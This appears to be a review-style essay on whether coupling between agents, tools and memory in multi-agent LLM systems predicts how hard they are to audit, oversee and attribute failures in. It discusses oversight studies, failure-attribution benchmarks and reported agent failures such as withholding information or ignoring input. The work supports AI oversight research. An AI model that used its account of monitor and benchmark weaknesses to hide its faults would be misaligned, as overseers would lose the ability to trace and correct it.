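# Measuring coupling between AI subsystems as an indicator of auditability

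## What coupling and auditability are, and why they might be linked

Coupling is the degree to which the parts of a system depend on one another. The term comes from software engineering, where low coupling has long been considered good design because it lets a programmer understand, repair or replace one part of a program without studying the rest. Many AI systems now also consist of several parts, typically agents. Each agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in steps and can call tools such as a search engine or a database. The agents pass text to one another and often share a memory store. Auditing such a system means watching it run, testing it, and working out what went wrong after a failure. The idea that coupling makes this work harder is old and plausible, but few people have tested it. If it is right, auditors could use a coupling score computed beforehand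 to predict which systems will need the most effort.

### Components, coupling and cohesion

A component is any part that an investigator treats as one unit in a measurement, such as an agent, a tool, a memory store, a module of code, or a part of a neural network. The choice of unit is somewhat arbitrary. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made the same point about the natural sciences, where an astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary and a biologist a single cell. The choice still affects the measurement, because coupling exists only between components. If an auditor counts two closely dependent agents as one, the measurement omits the coupling between them, although the system has not changed.

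The software sense of "coupling" goes back to Larry Constantine, who observed that the programs easiest to write and change consisted of simple, independent modules. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) defines coupling as "the measure of the strength of association established by a connection" between modules, where a connection is a reference in one place to something defined in another. Its strength depends on how complicated the connection is, whether it refers to the other module by name or to something inside it, and what it passes between them. Passing data is the weakest form, and no system can do without it. Passing a control signal, such as a flag that determines what the other module does, creates stronger coupling, and rewriting the other module's code creates stronger coupling still. LLM agents have rough equivalents, since one agent may hand another a table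 of figures, give it orders, or edit its standing instructions. Because coupling depends on so many factors, *Structured design* warns that "it is difficult to establish a simple index of coupling."

They did give a formula for one case, in which several modules share a store of data. Each module then depends on every other through every item in the store, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. With N items and M modules, an error or a change can travel along N × M × (M − 1) paths. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 such paths. By the same formula, five agents with a shared memory of 25 entries have 500. These are possible paths, and a given run may use very few of them.

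Cohesion, the companion term to coupling, describes how closely the elements within a component belong together. Stevens and colleagues rank it on a six-step scale, from elements that share a module by coincidence to elements that all serve a single function. Coupling tends to fall as cohesion rises, because putting related elements in the same component leaves fewer relations between components. Designers of LLM systems have adopted these terms. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a review of such systems, describes modularity in terms of high cohesion and minimal coupling. Of the studies it covers, 53, or half, considered modularity, and five considered analysability, the quality closest to auditability.

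### What an auditor wants from a system

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish accountability, auditing and auditability. Accountability is the goal of being able to determine whether a system complied with policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened. Auditability is the system property that makes both possible. They say it requires a usable record of actions, the context of those actions, enough detail to decide whether a policy was broken, a traceable chain of responsibility, and protection of the record against tampering.

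Under their formal definition, a run is auditable if it meets a threshold for each of these conditions. The definition doesn't include the time an auditor needs to detect a violation or the effort of verifying the record, so a system can be auditable in their sense and still be slow and laborious to audit. This leaves out too much for studying coupling, because we would expect coupling to affect the effort an audit takes. A more useful definition of auditability is how well an auditor can oversee a system, check it part by part, and trace its failures to their source, for a given effort and access.

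These are three separate outcomes, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A chain of agents that completes hundreds of steps a minute and logs every one may be easy to trace afterwards but impossible for a person to follow live. Failure attribution means naming the component and the step responsible for a failed run. In a single large agent with no internal divisions, naming the component is trivial because there is only one, but checking the system part by part is impossible. Researchers have built benchmarks for failure attribution, but a coupling score that predicted attribution would not necessarily predict the other two outcomes.

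### Structural, statistical and causal coupling

Two agents may "depend on each other" in quite different senses, and much confusion comes from measuring one and drawing conclusions about another.

Structural coupling is dependence that an auditor can read from code, configuration or message routes, whether or not anything passes through the connection. If an agent receives another agent's message at every step but produces exactly what it would have produced without it, the two are only structurally coupled. *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) reports something close to this in small experiments, where exchanging text did not measurably shift the outputs of agents with identical personas relative to isolation.

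Components are statistically coupled when their behaviour is correlated or shares information. For example, two agents that never communicate but run the same model tend to make the same mistakes on the same inputs. A diagram of message routes would not show this coupling, and changing one agent's output would not affect the other.

Causal coupling is dependence that an experimenter demonstrates by changing one component and observing a change in another, or in the final output. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) measured how much communicating GPT-4o agents influenced each other's outputs. Liu found that the coupling disappeared once the prompt no longer contained information from the other agents, and found no sign of a cumulative effect across rounds. Seeing the agents agree would not have been enough to tell whether their messages or their shared model produced the agreement. Components can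 also be causally coupled when the configuration shows no link between them, for instance when two agents share a limited quota of database calls and one uses it up.

### The argument from joint states

The usual argument that coupling makes an audit harder is based on counting the cases an auditor has to check. Suppose a system has five components, each with four possible states. A memory store, for example, might be empty, current, out of date or corrupted. To check a component, the auditor puts it in each state and observes what it does.

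If the components are independent, each one behaves the same way in a given state whatever the others are doing. The auditor can then check them one at a time, which takes 5 × 4 = 20 checks for five components with four states each. If they are not independent, a component that behaves well while the memory is current may misbehave while the memory is out of date, so checking the component alone proves little. In the worst case the auditor has to check every combination of states, which takes 4⁵ = 1,024 checks. In general, n components with k states each need nk checks if they are independent and up to kⁿ if they are not.

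Most systems would fall somewhere in between. If the five components form a group of two and a group of three with no dependence between the groups, the auditor needs 16 + 64 = 80 checks. If they form a chain in which each component responds only to its own state and the state of the one before it, the auditor needs 68 (four for the first component and sixteen for each of the others). So a system can be connected from end to end and still need far fewer checks than the worst case. The number of links matters less than how many components' states jointly determine what any one component does, which a coupling score that only counts links does not measure.

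A similar count applies to failure attribution. If exactly one of five components caused a failure, there are five possible explanations, but if any combination of them could have caused it, there are 31. Live oversight takes more attention, because a person watching one component has to keep the condition of the others in mind to know whether that component's behaviour is acceptable.

The argument is about causal coupling. Two isolated agents that run the same model can still be checked separately. Their statistical coupling is a problem because neither can be relied on to catch the other's errors. Even when agents are independent, separate checks may not show whether the whole system follows a rule. Two purchasing agents may each stay within their own limit but together overspend the budget, because the budget applies to their total spending.

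The arithmetic is correct, but it matters for real audits only if some empirical claims are also true. One is that real systems enter many of their possible joint states. The figure of 1,024 is a maximum. If the planning agent always finishes before the writing agent starts, most combinations can't occur, and an auditor who knows this can skip them. On the other hand, an agent that reads and writes free text has no natural division into four states, and the way the auditor groups its conditions may hide the combination that causes trouble.

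Another is that auditors cannot see the links. Simon has an example that illustrates this, although he used it for a different purpose. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about five hundred attempts will do. The lock still requires all ten dials to be right at once, but the burglar now gets a separate signal from each. An auditor with a good record of what passed between components is in a similar position, so coupling might not make the audit much harder.

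Present records seem to fall short of this. A trace, the recorded sequence of a run's inputs, outputs and tool calls, shows what each step did but not what it relied on, as Nian and colleagues observe, so the auditor has to infer the dependencies. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, also find that existing approaches may log messages, tool calls and task dependencies, but no single record combines the outstanding tasks, the agent responsible for each, and the grounds for marking a task as done or changed. When they recorded all of this together, they could reconstruct exactly which pieces of work lacked justification and which had gone to the wrong agent. This supports the premise as a description of current practice but counts against it as a law, because the links are hard to see when few people record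 them.

The remaining claim is that an auditor can measure coupling before the audit, and with less effort than the audit would take. Structural coupling looks promising when the links between subsystems are fixed, because the auditor can read them before the system runs. Agents that decide during a run which others to consult have no fixed links to read, and statistical and causal coupling can be measured only by observing runs.

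### Two older sources of the idea

Simon explained why the worst case might be rare. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If temperatures start out uneven, they even out within each room in hours, but take days to even out between rooms. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, an observer can measure the temperature throughout the building with one thermometer per room.

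This is encouraging for an auditor, who could check each part of a nearly decomposable system closely and the connections between parts only in summary. Simon also thought such systems were common, because complex things assemble much faster from stable sub-assemblies than from loose pieces. But whether a collection of LLM agents resembles his building is an open question. In his account the weak links eventually dominate, so a short test may miss an influence that builds up slowly through a memory store. Simon also had to make an exception for the economy, because consumption has strong links to nearly every other sector, and a shared memory could easily have similar links to nearly every agent.

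The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory by studying accidents, in particular the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The theory holds that some systems will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between components that people cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects the others. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* lists its signs as no room for delay, a fixed sequence of steps, a single way to reach the goal, and little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions, while a university has complex interactions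 but is loosely coupled, since a substitute can take over for an absent teacher. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided. Three of them had occurred before, and the staff could have handled any one of the four on its own. Checking each part separately would have found four manageable faults and no reason to expect a meltdown.

Perrow and Constantine mean different things by coupling. Perrow classes feedback loops, shared connections and interconnected subsystems as complexity, though a software engineer would call them coupling. He uses "coupling" mostly to describe how much time and slack a system has. Even sympathetic readers draw the boundary between complexity and coupling differently. Dulac and colleagues think it follows from the definitions that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the dam example. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic,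 because designers can reduce coupling on purpose. Their example is air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake.

Critics still object that nobody knows how to measure Perrow's terms. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calls the concepts ill-defined and says the theory covers only a very small category of accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record, however long, can rule out a future normal accident. A prediction about audit effort is at least easier to refute, because audits happen far more often than meltdowns.

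One attempt to supply the missing numbers is *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Wolf's study of oil refineries. It used an index of the maximum number of states a plant could be in, and found more fires, explosions and accidental releases at plants with high complexity and tight coupling. But the index depends on the number of process units, pipes and junctions, and a plant with more pipes has more places to leak, so size alone might explain part of the result.

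Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* comes closer to the auditor's problem. He had 32 volunteers operate complex and simple versions of a simulated office lighting system, then compared their ratings with 15 measures computed from a graph of the system's dependencies. Five of the measures were associated with lower ratings for predictability, observability and usability. In the first of three scenarios, median predictability was 2.42 out of 5 for the complex version and 4.38 for the simple one, while observability differed much less, at 3.79 against 4.38. This is some evidence that a measure computed from a dependency graph can track how opaque a system seems to its users. But the study covered only one small system, and Sammarco varied its complexity deliberately, so the measures were likely to rank the two versions the same way. The volunteers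 also carried out ordinary tasks and were not asked to find faults.

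## Choosing and scoring the audit outcome to be predicted

Investigators can find out whether a coupling score is useful only by comparing it with an outcome measured in audits. They should choose that outcome in advance, because almost any score will predict one outcome if there are enough to pick from. Live oversight, part-by-part checking and failure attribution each need their own measure. The rest of this section is mostly about attribution because researchers have measured it best.

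### Reviewer time and planted faults

The natural measures for oversight are how long a reviewer takes and what share of the faults they find. Experimenters usually plant faults, because nobody knows how many an ordinary run contains. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a study in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to look for errors in an agent-written paper that the experimenters had corrupted. Some had only the paper and its code, while others could also question an AI audit agent. A study of coupling could keep this design but vary the system under review instead of the reviewer's tools.

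The audit outcome would need to measure both accuracy and effort, because one can improve without the other. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Confidence is a poor substitute for either measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran only generic checks. It also cites a measure that combines accuracy and effort, the amount of human review a system needs to reach a fixed level of reliability. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same target. A good coupling score would have to explain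 such differences in review rates.

Reviewers are also affected by the evidence they are given and the error rate they expect. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students judged whether an update had preserved an agent's behaviour. They took a median of 95 seconds per item when they saw only the changes, 83 seconds when they also had three traces, and 61 seconds when they had the changes and a set of generated tests. Unless reviewers get the same kind of evidence about every system, differences in documentation could be mistaken for an effect of coupling. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer was told to expect errors 3% of the time when the true rate was 30%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, compared with none of 40 when it knew the true rate. Reviewers who know that a system has a low coupling score might also check less, so they shouldn't see the score.

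### From findings about the parts to the whole

Agents that each pass their own safety evaluation can still fail when they work together, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such failures may take several rounds of interaction to appear. The outcome to measure here is how well the components' test results predict results for the whole system.

*ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do academic research, has a suitable design. It divides the work into three stages, with later stages using the output of earlier ones. In end-to-end mode the stages run in sequence, so mistakes can carry over from one stage to the next, while in isolated mode the benchmark gives each stage correct input.

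Suppose each of three stages succeeds on 90% of tasks in isolation. If the stages fail independently and any one failure ruins the result, the whole system should succeed on 0.9³, or about 73%, of tasks. If it succeeds on 60%, the prediction is off by 13 points. An investigator could calculate this error for many systems and see whether it grows with coupling. A system can also do better than predicted. If all three stages fail on the same hard tasks, the system will succeed on 90%.

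Predicting a gap between the parts and the whole risks circularity, because such a gap is itself a sign of coupling. A coupling score computed from the same runs as the gap would predict it almost by construction, so the score should come from separate runs or, better, from the system's structure.

Component tests can also show where a fault is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, divided an ordering agent into layers such as routing, memory and safety, and wrote separate tests for each. When they deliberately broke something, the layer tests located the fault even where an overall score did not reveal it. But these tests ran without the language model, so they are weak evidence about components whose behaviour varies from run to run.

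### What counts as the cause of a failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. About 42% of the recorded failures were specification problems, such as disobeying the task or losing the conversation history. Another 37% were misalignment between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's input, and 21% were missing or faulty verification. They began with about 200 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts the current total above 1,600.

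Coupling seems most relevant to misalignment between agents, so a test of a coupling score should report results for each MAST category. But a MAST label describes a whole run and doesn't establish what caused the failure or at which step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that Cemri and colleagues found verification failures in many successful runs too.

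Attribution benchmarks ask for something more specific. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which an auditor names the responsible agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which they name the exact decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest point in a run after which failure is inevitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define it as

t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t ends in failure }

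and hold the component that acted at t* responsible.

For example, a small system that writes factual reports might have a planner, a searcher, a writer, a verifier and a shared memory store. The planner divides up the task at step 1. At step 2 the searcher saves a wrong date to memory, and at step 3 the writer copies it into the draft. At step 4 the verifier, which is supposed to check the draft against its sources, misses the error and approves the draft. At step 5 the planner sends the report. The verifier is responsible because failure became inevitable at step 4. Until then, it could still have caught the error.

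*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule, which selects the earliest step at which correcting one mistake would have turned failure into success. Correcting either step 2 or step 4 would have saved the report, so this rule would assign the failure to the searcher, at step 2. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, but its AI judge estimates the effect of a correction from the trace, without rerunning anything.

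Both answers are valid. A developer who wants fewer bad dates needs to know about the searcher, and one who wants to know why the safeguard failed needs to know about the verifier. But choosing between them could distort a study of coupling. Adding a verifier adds links, and under the inevitability rule it also moves the label from step 2 to step 4, although the original mistake is no easier or harder to find. A coupling score could then appear to predict attribution accuracy because the label had moved. Recording both the origin of the error and the missed check would avoid this. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) goes further and separates a fault's origin from its activation, its first visible sign, its later symptoms and the final failure.

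The inevitability rule also requires judgement about which continuations are "feasible". Language models vary from run to run, so the writer, or the planner just before sending the report, might have noticed the wrong date by chance. If catching the mistake by chance counted, the decisive step would move towards the end of almost every run. Chen and colleagues instead ask whether a later component was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake.

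### Who&When and newer models

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution in multi-agent systems. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems answering questions that required web searches and other tools. Most of the systems are teams that an algorithm assembled for a single question. The rest of the failures come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels.

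The table compares GPT-4o's results from 2025, obtained without access to the correct answer, with results that Zheng, Wu and colleagues published in October 2026 in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. "All at once" means the model read the whole trace before answering, and "step by step" means it judged one step at a time.

| Accuracy (%) | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
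|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 53 | 4 | 51 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 33 | 9 | 26 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68 | 36 | 65 | 52 |
| Opus 4.8 | 79 | 39 | 62 | 46 |
| Opus 5 | 82 | 36 | 67 | 51 |

Models have improved much, but finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent. On the hand-crafted runs, Opus 5 names the right agent in 82% of cases and the right step in 36%. The newer figures are also imprecise because the percentages imply test sets of only 28 hand-crafted and 63 generated runs. Opus 5 therefore found the step in 10 of 28 hand-crafted runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 54%. It scored lower than Opus 4.8 by only one run.

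Raw accuracy is misleading when systems differ in size. When GPT-4o read each run all at once, it named the responsible agent about equally often in hand-crafted and generated systems, but a random guess is much more likely to be right in the generated ones. One correction is to subtract the accuracy of random guessing from the measured accuracy, then divide by the difference between perfect accuracy and random guessing. GPT-4o then scores 47% on the hand-crafted runs and 31% on the generated ones. Without such a correction, a coupling score that mostly reflects the number of components would predict attribution accuracy simply because larger systems have more wrong answers to choose from.

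Trace length also affects accuracy. In hand-crafted runs of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o's step-level accuracy fell almost to zero. Exact matching may be too strict for runs this long, since an auditor who picks a step close to the right one can read the neighbouring steps. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the label, GPT-4o's all-at-once accuracy on the hand-crafted runs rose from about 4% to 43%.

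A low score may also reflect the auditor's limitations. Zheng and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen 7B, to find the decisive step in generated runs, and it found the step in at most 14% of them with any of three prompts. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 48%. They conclude that the model's activations contain information missing from its answers, though the classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels and may have learned patterns in them. Comparing systems therefore requires using the same auditor, or preferably the same set of auditors, for all of them.

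### TraceElephant: similar architectures, different records

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant because Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. TraceElephant has 220 failed runs from three systems. Each run comes with every input and output, the agents' configuration, and an environment for rerunning it. Magentic-One accounts for 91 of the runs, Captain-Agent for 85 and SWE-Agent for 44. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, and the benchmark treats its planning and tool-use modules as components.

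Three experts labelled the runs. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is reasonable, but some step labels must have been settled by negotiation.

In the main test, GPT-4o could move around the trace and inspect individual steps, and it had the correct answer or the test result. It named the component in 67% of failures for both Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, and 64% for SWE-Agent. It named the step in 31% of failures for the first two systems and 30% for SWE-Agent. The components of these systems depend on one another in very different ways, so the similar results are discouraging for a coupling score. This evidence isn't decisive, because SWE-Agent worked on different tasks and three systems are too few to test a relationship.

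Observability had a much larger effect. Step-level accuracy fell from 0.30 to 0.23 without the description of the system and its agents, to 0.19 without the inputs, and to 0.17 without either. Agent-level accuracy fell less, from 0.66 to 0.54. Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step-level accuracy by 76%, which is a relative figure for a gain of 13 percentage points. Researchers who compare a well-documented system with a poorly documented one could easily mistake this effect for an effect of coupling.

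The auditor proposed up to three candidate steps, reran the task from each with a corrected input, and checked whether the problem recurred in the next three steps. This raised step-level accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but barely changed agent-level accuracy. Because the reruns stopped well before the end of the task, they tested whether a correction improved behaviour locally, not whether it would have made the whole task succeed.

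In Magentic-One, GPT-4o found the decisive step in 8% of early failures, 19% of middle ones and 52% of late ones. Its accuracy was fairly stable in the other two systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake by the orchestrator, such as a bad division of the task, becomes visible only after later work has failed. This is plausibly an effect of coupling, since later steps depend on the early plan. But Magentic-One would have the same overall coupling score in all three cases, so a single score per system can't account for the variation, though a score for each component or step might.

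### Injected errors can be too easy to find

Labeling natural failures takes a lot of work, so newer benchmarks often create failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that failed as a result. The labels therefore have a firm causal basis, but the failures may not resemble natural ones.

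Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, applied the same attribution method to both benchmarks. On Magentic-One it found the step in 31% of the natural failures and 81% of the injected ones. The runs may have differed in other ways, but this gap is larger than any between architectures with injected errors, where accuracy was 57% for a system of debating agents and 65% for a pipeline. (Their method also uses the dependencies between steps, and knowing the topology can help with diagnosis.)

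Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, show one reason why injected errors can be easy to locate. In 310 of 311 runs of a text-game agent in Who&When Pro, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the injected error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, scored 59%. On a benchmark that mixes injected errors with natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that saw one step at a time tied at 50%. The classifier scored 66% on injected errors and 20% on natural failures, while GPT-4.1 scored 48% and 55%. A coupling score that predicts accuracy on injected errors might be predicting how conspicuous the injections are, so the test should include natural failures as well.

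Rerunning a natural failure with one step changed is a better way to find its cause, if the rerun starts from the same state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states and simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. The restored copies all agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when the tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 of 24 when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, and restoring it removed every discrepancy. The test used no language model and the final grades never changed, so it remains unclear how often the problem would lead an auditor to the wrong cause.

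### When several causes are defensible

All of these scores assume one correct answer per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) drops that assumption in MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure and explained what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. Some of this disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expert might count it as a mistake if an agent didn't search the web first, while another might think it reasonable to start by writing code.

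These figures probably overstate how much experts would disagree about the decisive step, because the experts in MP-Bench could mark any number of steps and had no shared rule for choosing them. TraceElephant's experts had such a rule and agreed fairly well. Cemri and colleagues found that agreement on MAST also rose, from 0.24 to 0.88, after they refined the definitions. But experts can agree on one step even when several contributed to the failure. The searcher's wrong date and the verifier's missed check both contributed to the bad report, whichever one the rule selects.

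Using a single label per failure also limits how high an auditor can score. Suppose half of all qualified experts would blame the searcher for a failure, 30% the verifier and 20% the planner. If the label comes from one of these experts chosen at random, no auditor can expect to match it more than half the time. More tightly coupled systems may well have more defensible causes per failure. Auditors would then score lower on those systems even if they understood them perfectly well.

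In and colleagues avoid this by ranking steps by how many experts marked them and giving an auditor credit for placing the widely marked steps near the top. On their 0-to-1 scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that the design of earlier benchmarks made language models look bad at attribution. That seems too strong, because a score of 0.44 leaves plenty of room for improvement and newer models have done much better on Who&When with its single labels unchanged.

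If scoring accepts several causes, an auditor can gain credit by blaming every agent. Xu and Gao found that on Aegis, a benchmark that asks for the set of faulty agents, naming every agent scored 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50%. When they counted only exactly correct sets, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 21%.

A test of coupling would be most informative if it kept each expert's answer and treated disagreement as a separate outcome. If experts disagree more about tightly coupled systems, but auditors do as well on those systems as on loosely coupled ones when the experts agree, coupling mainly makes responsibility ambiguous. If auditors do worse on tightly coupled systems even when the experts agree, coupling makes the cause harder to find. Better records might help auditors find the cause, but they wouldn't settle which of several real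 causes to blame.

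## Listing the components and finding how they depend on each other

Before computing a coupling score, an auditor needs to list the system's components and record which ones depend on which. This map can be wrong, and one that misses dependencies will make the system look less coupled than it is. Two auditors who map the same system differently will get different scores from the same formula.

### From a boundary to a matrix

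The auditor first decides what to count as part of the system. This may be only the agents, or it may also include the tools they call, the stores they write to and the models they run on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an inventory called an agent bill of materials, which covers model weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, the initial contents of memory and connected tool servers. Any of these can change what an agent does, so the auditor should report any that are left out.

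The next choice is the size of the units. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that this depends on the observer's access. A content-moderation service looks like one component to an outside auditor, but someone inside the company sees a model, several filters and a review queue. It also makes sense to match the units to the audit outcome. If the outcome is agent-level accuracy, the units should be agents, because there are no labels for anything smaller.

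The auditor then writes down what each unit reads and writes. This is easy for the pipeline in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025). The planner receives a question, the executor receives the question and the planner's answer, and the critic receives the question and both answers, which makes three links. Barrak recorded the answer at each stage to see where errors began. But this tracing came with structured handoffs, which raised accuracy on one benchmark from 57% to 77% when GPT-4o filled all three roles. If an auditor restructures handoffs to map a system, the map may not describe the original system.

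The usual way to record the links is a design structure matrix, a square table with the same components as rows and columns. *Recovery of Architecture Module Views using an Optimized Algorithm* (2017) defines the cell in row i and column j as the dependency from i to j. According to DSMweb's guide *different dsm types*, each matrix should contain only one type of relationship. Adding "reads the output of" to "runs on the same model as" would give a total with no clear meaning.

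For example, a system of five agents might answer technical questions by writing a program. The planner P writes a plan, and the researcher R reads it. The coder C reads the plan and R's findings. The tester T reads C's code, and the report writer W reads the code and T's results. In the matrix, a 1 means that the row's agent reads the output of the column's agent.

| | P | R | C | T | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
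| **P** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **R** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **W** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system has 6 of the 20 possible links off the diagonal, or 30%. All 6 are below the diagonal, so no agent depends on a later one.

Variant two adds one link by having P read T, so that P can revise the plan when a test fails. This puts a 1 above the diagonal and creates a loop, because P now depends on T, T on C, and C on P.

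Variant three adds to the original system a shared memory, M, that all five agents read and write. M becomes the sixth row and column of the matrix. Each agent depends on M, and M's contents depend on each agent, which adds ten links and brings the total to 16 of 30 possible links, or 53%. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a tool that maps agent programs from their code, represents shared memory the same way, as a path from the writer through the store to the reader. An auditor could instead omit M and link every agent directly to every other, which would give 20 of 20, or 100%. An auditor who overlooked M would get the original matrix and a score of 30%.

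### Merging and splitting components

The size of the components can change the coupling score as much as a real change to the system does. The table shows the original system divided into components in four ways.

| Units | Components | Links | Share of possible links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents | 5 | 6 | 30% |
| C and T merged | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| P and W merged | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| C split into three | 7 | 8 | 19% |

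An auditor might merge P and W if the same agent makes the plan at the start and writes the report at the end. The merged component reads C and T, while R and C read the merged component, so every component now depends on every other, directly or indirectly, even though the system behaves as it did before. In the last row, the coder is split into one part that reads the plan, one that reads the research, and one that combines their work into code. This raises the number of links but lowers the share of possible links, so whether coupling appears to rise or fall depends on which score the auditor uses.

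The level of detail also affects modularity scores for physical machines. In *Level of Modularity at Different Levels of System Granularity*, Chiriac, Hölttä-Otto and colleagues (2011) measured the modularity of 88 idealised designs and one real printing system at two levels of detail. The printing system looked slightly integral, meaning that its parts were somewhat interdependent, at the coarser level and quite modular at the finer one. But a change in modularity could go in the same direction at both levels. This suggests that comparing two versions of a system using the same units is safer than relying heavily on a single score.

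Merging components can hide dependencies, though. With P and W merged, variant two has exactly the same matrix as the original, and its new feedback link disappears, because the merged component was already reading T. An auditor can partly guard against this by computing the score at several levels of detail and checking whether the systems rank in the same order each time.

### Code, traces and interviews

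An auditor can identify components and their dependencies from design documents and code, from traces of real runs, or from interviews with the people who build and operate the system, but each source misses different ones.

| Source | Shared memory | Common base model | Common tools | Closed suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and code | Shows declared stores, may miss improvised ones | Usually names the model | Shows which agents can call a tool, may miss its side effects | Show only the interface |
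| Traces | Show it if they log reads and writes | Show it if they log the model for each call | Show calls, not what happens inside the tool | Show only what goes in and comes out |
| Interviews | Reveal it if someone knows about it | Staff usually know | Staff may know about shared accounts and limits | Depend on what the supplier will disclose |

Code is the easiest place to start, but different tools extract such different maps from it that their coupling scores are not comparable. Wang and colleagues ran three tools on 60 agent programs. AgentFlow found a median of 17 components and 28 links per program, Agent-Wiz found 4 and 0, and Agentic Radar found 2.5 and 2 and failed on 29 programs. Part of the gap arises because AgentFlow also counts memory stores and approval rules, which the other two did not recover.

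Code also shows what a program permits, so the map will include links that few runs use. AgentFlow can miss links that developers build by hand instead of through a standard framework. Wang and colleagues inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged as risky, and found nine that it should have flagged. It missed most of these because of custom code or tools attached during a run.

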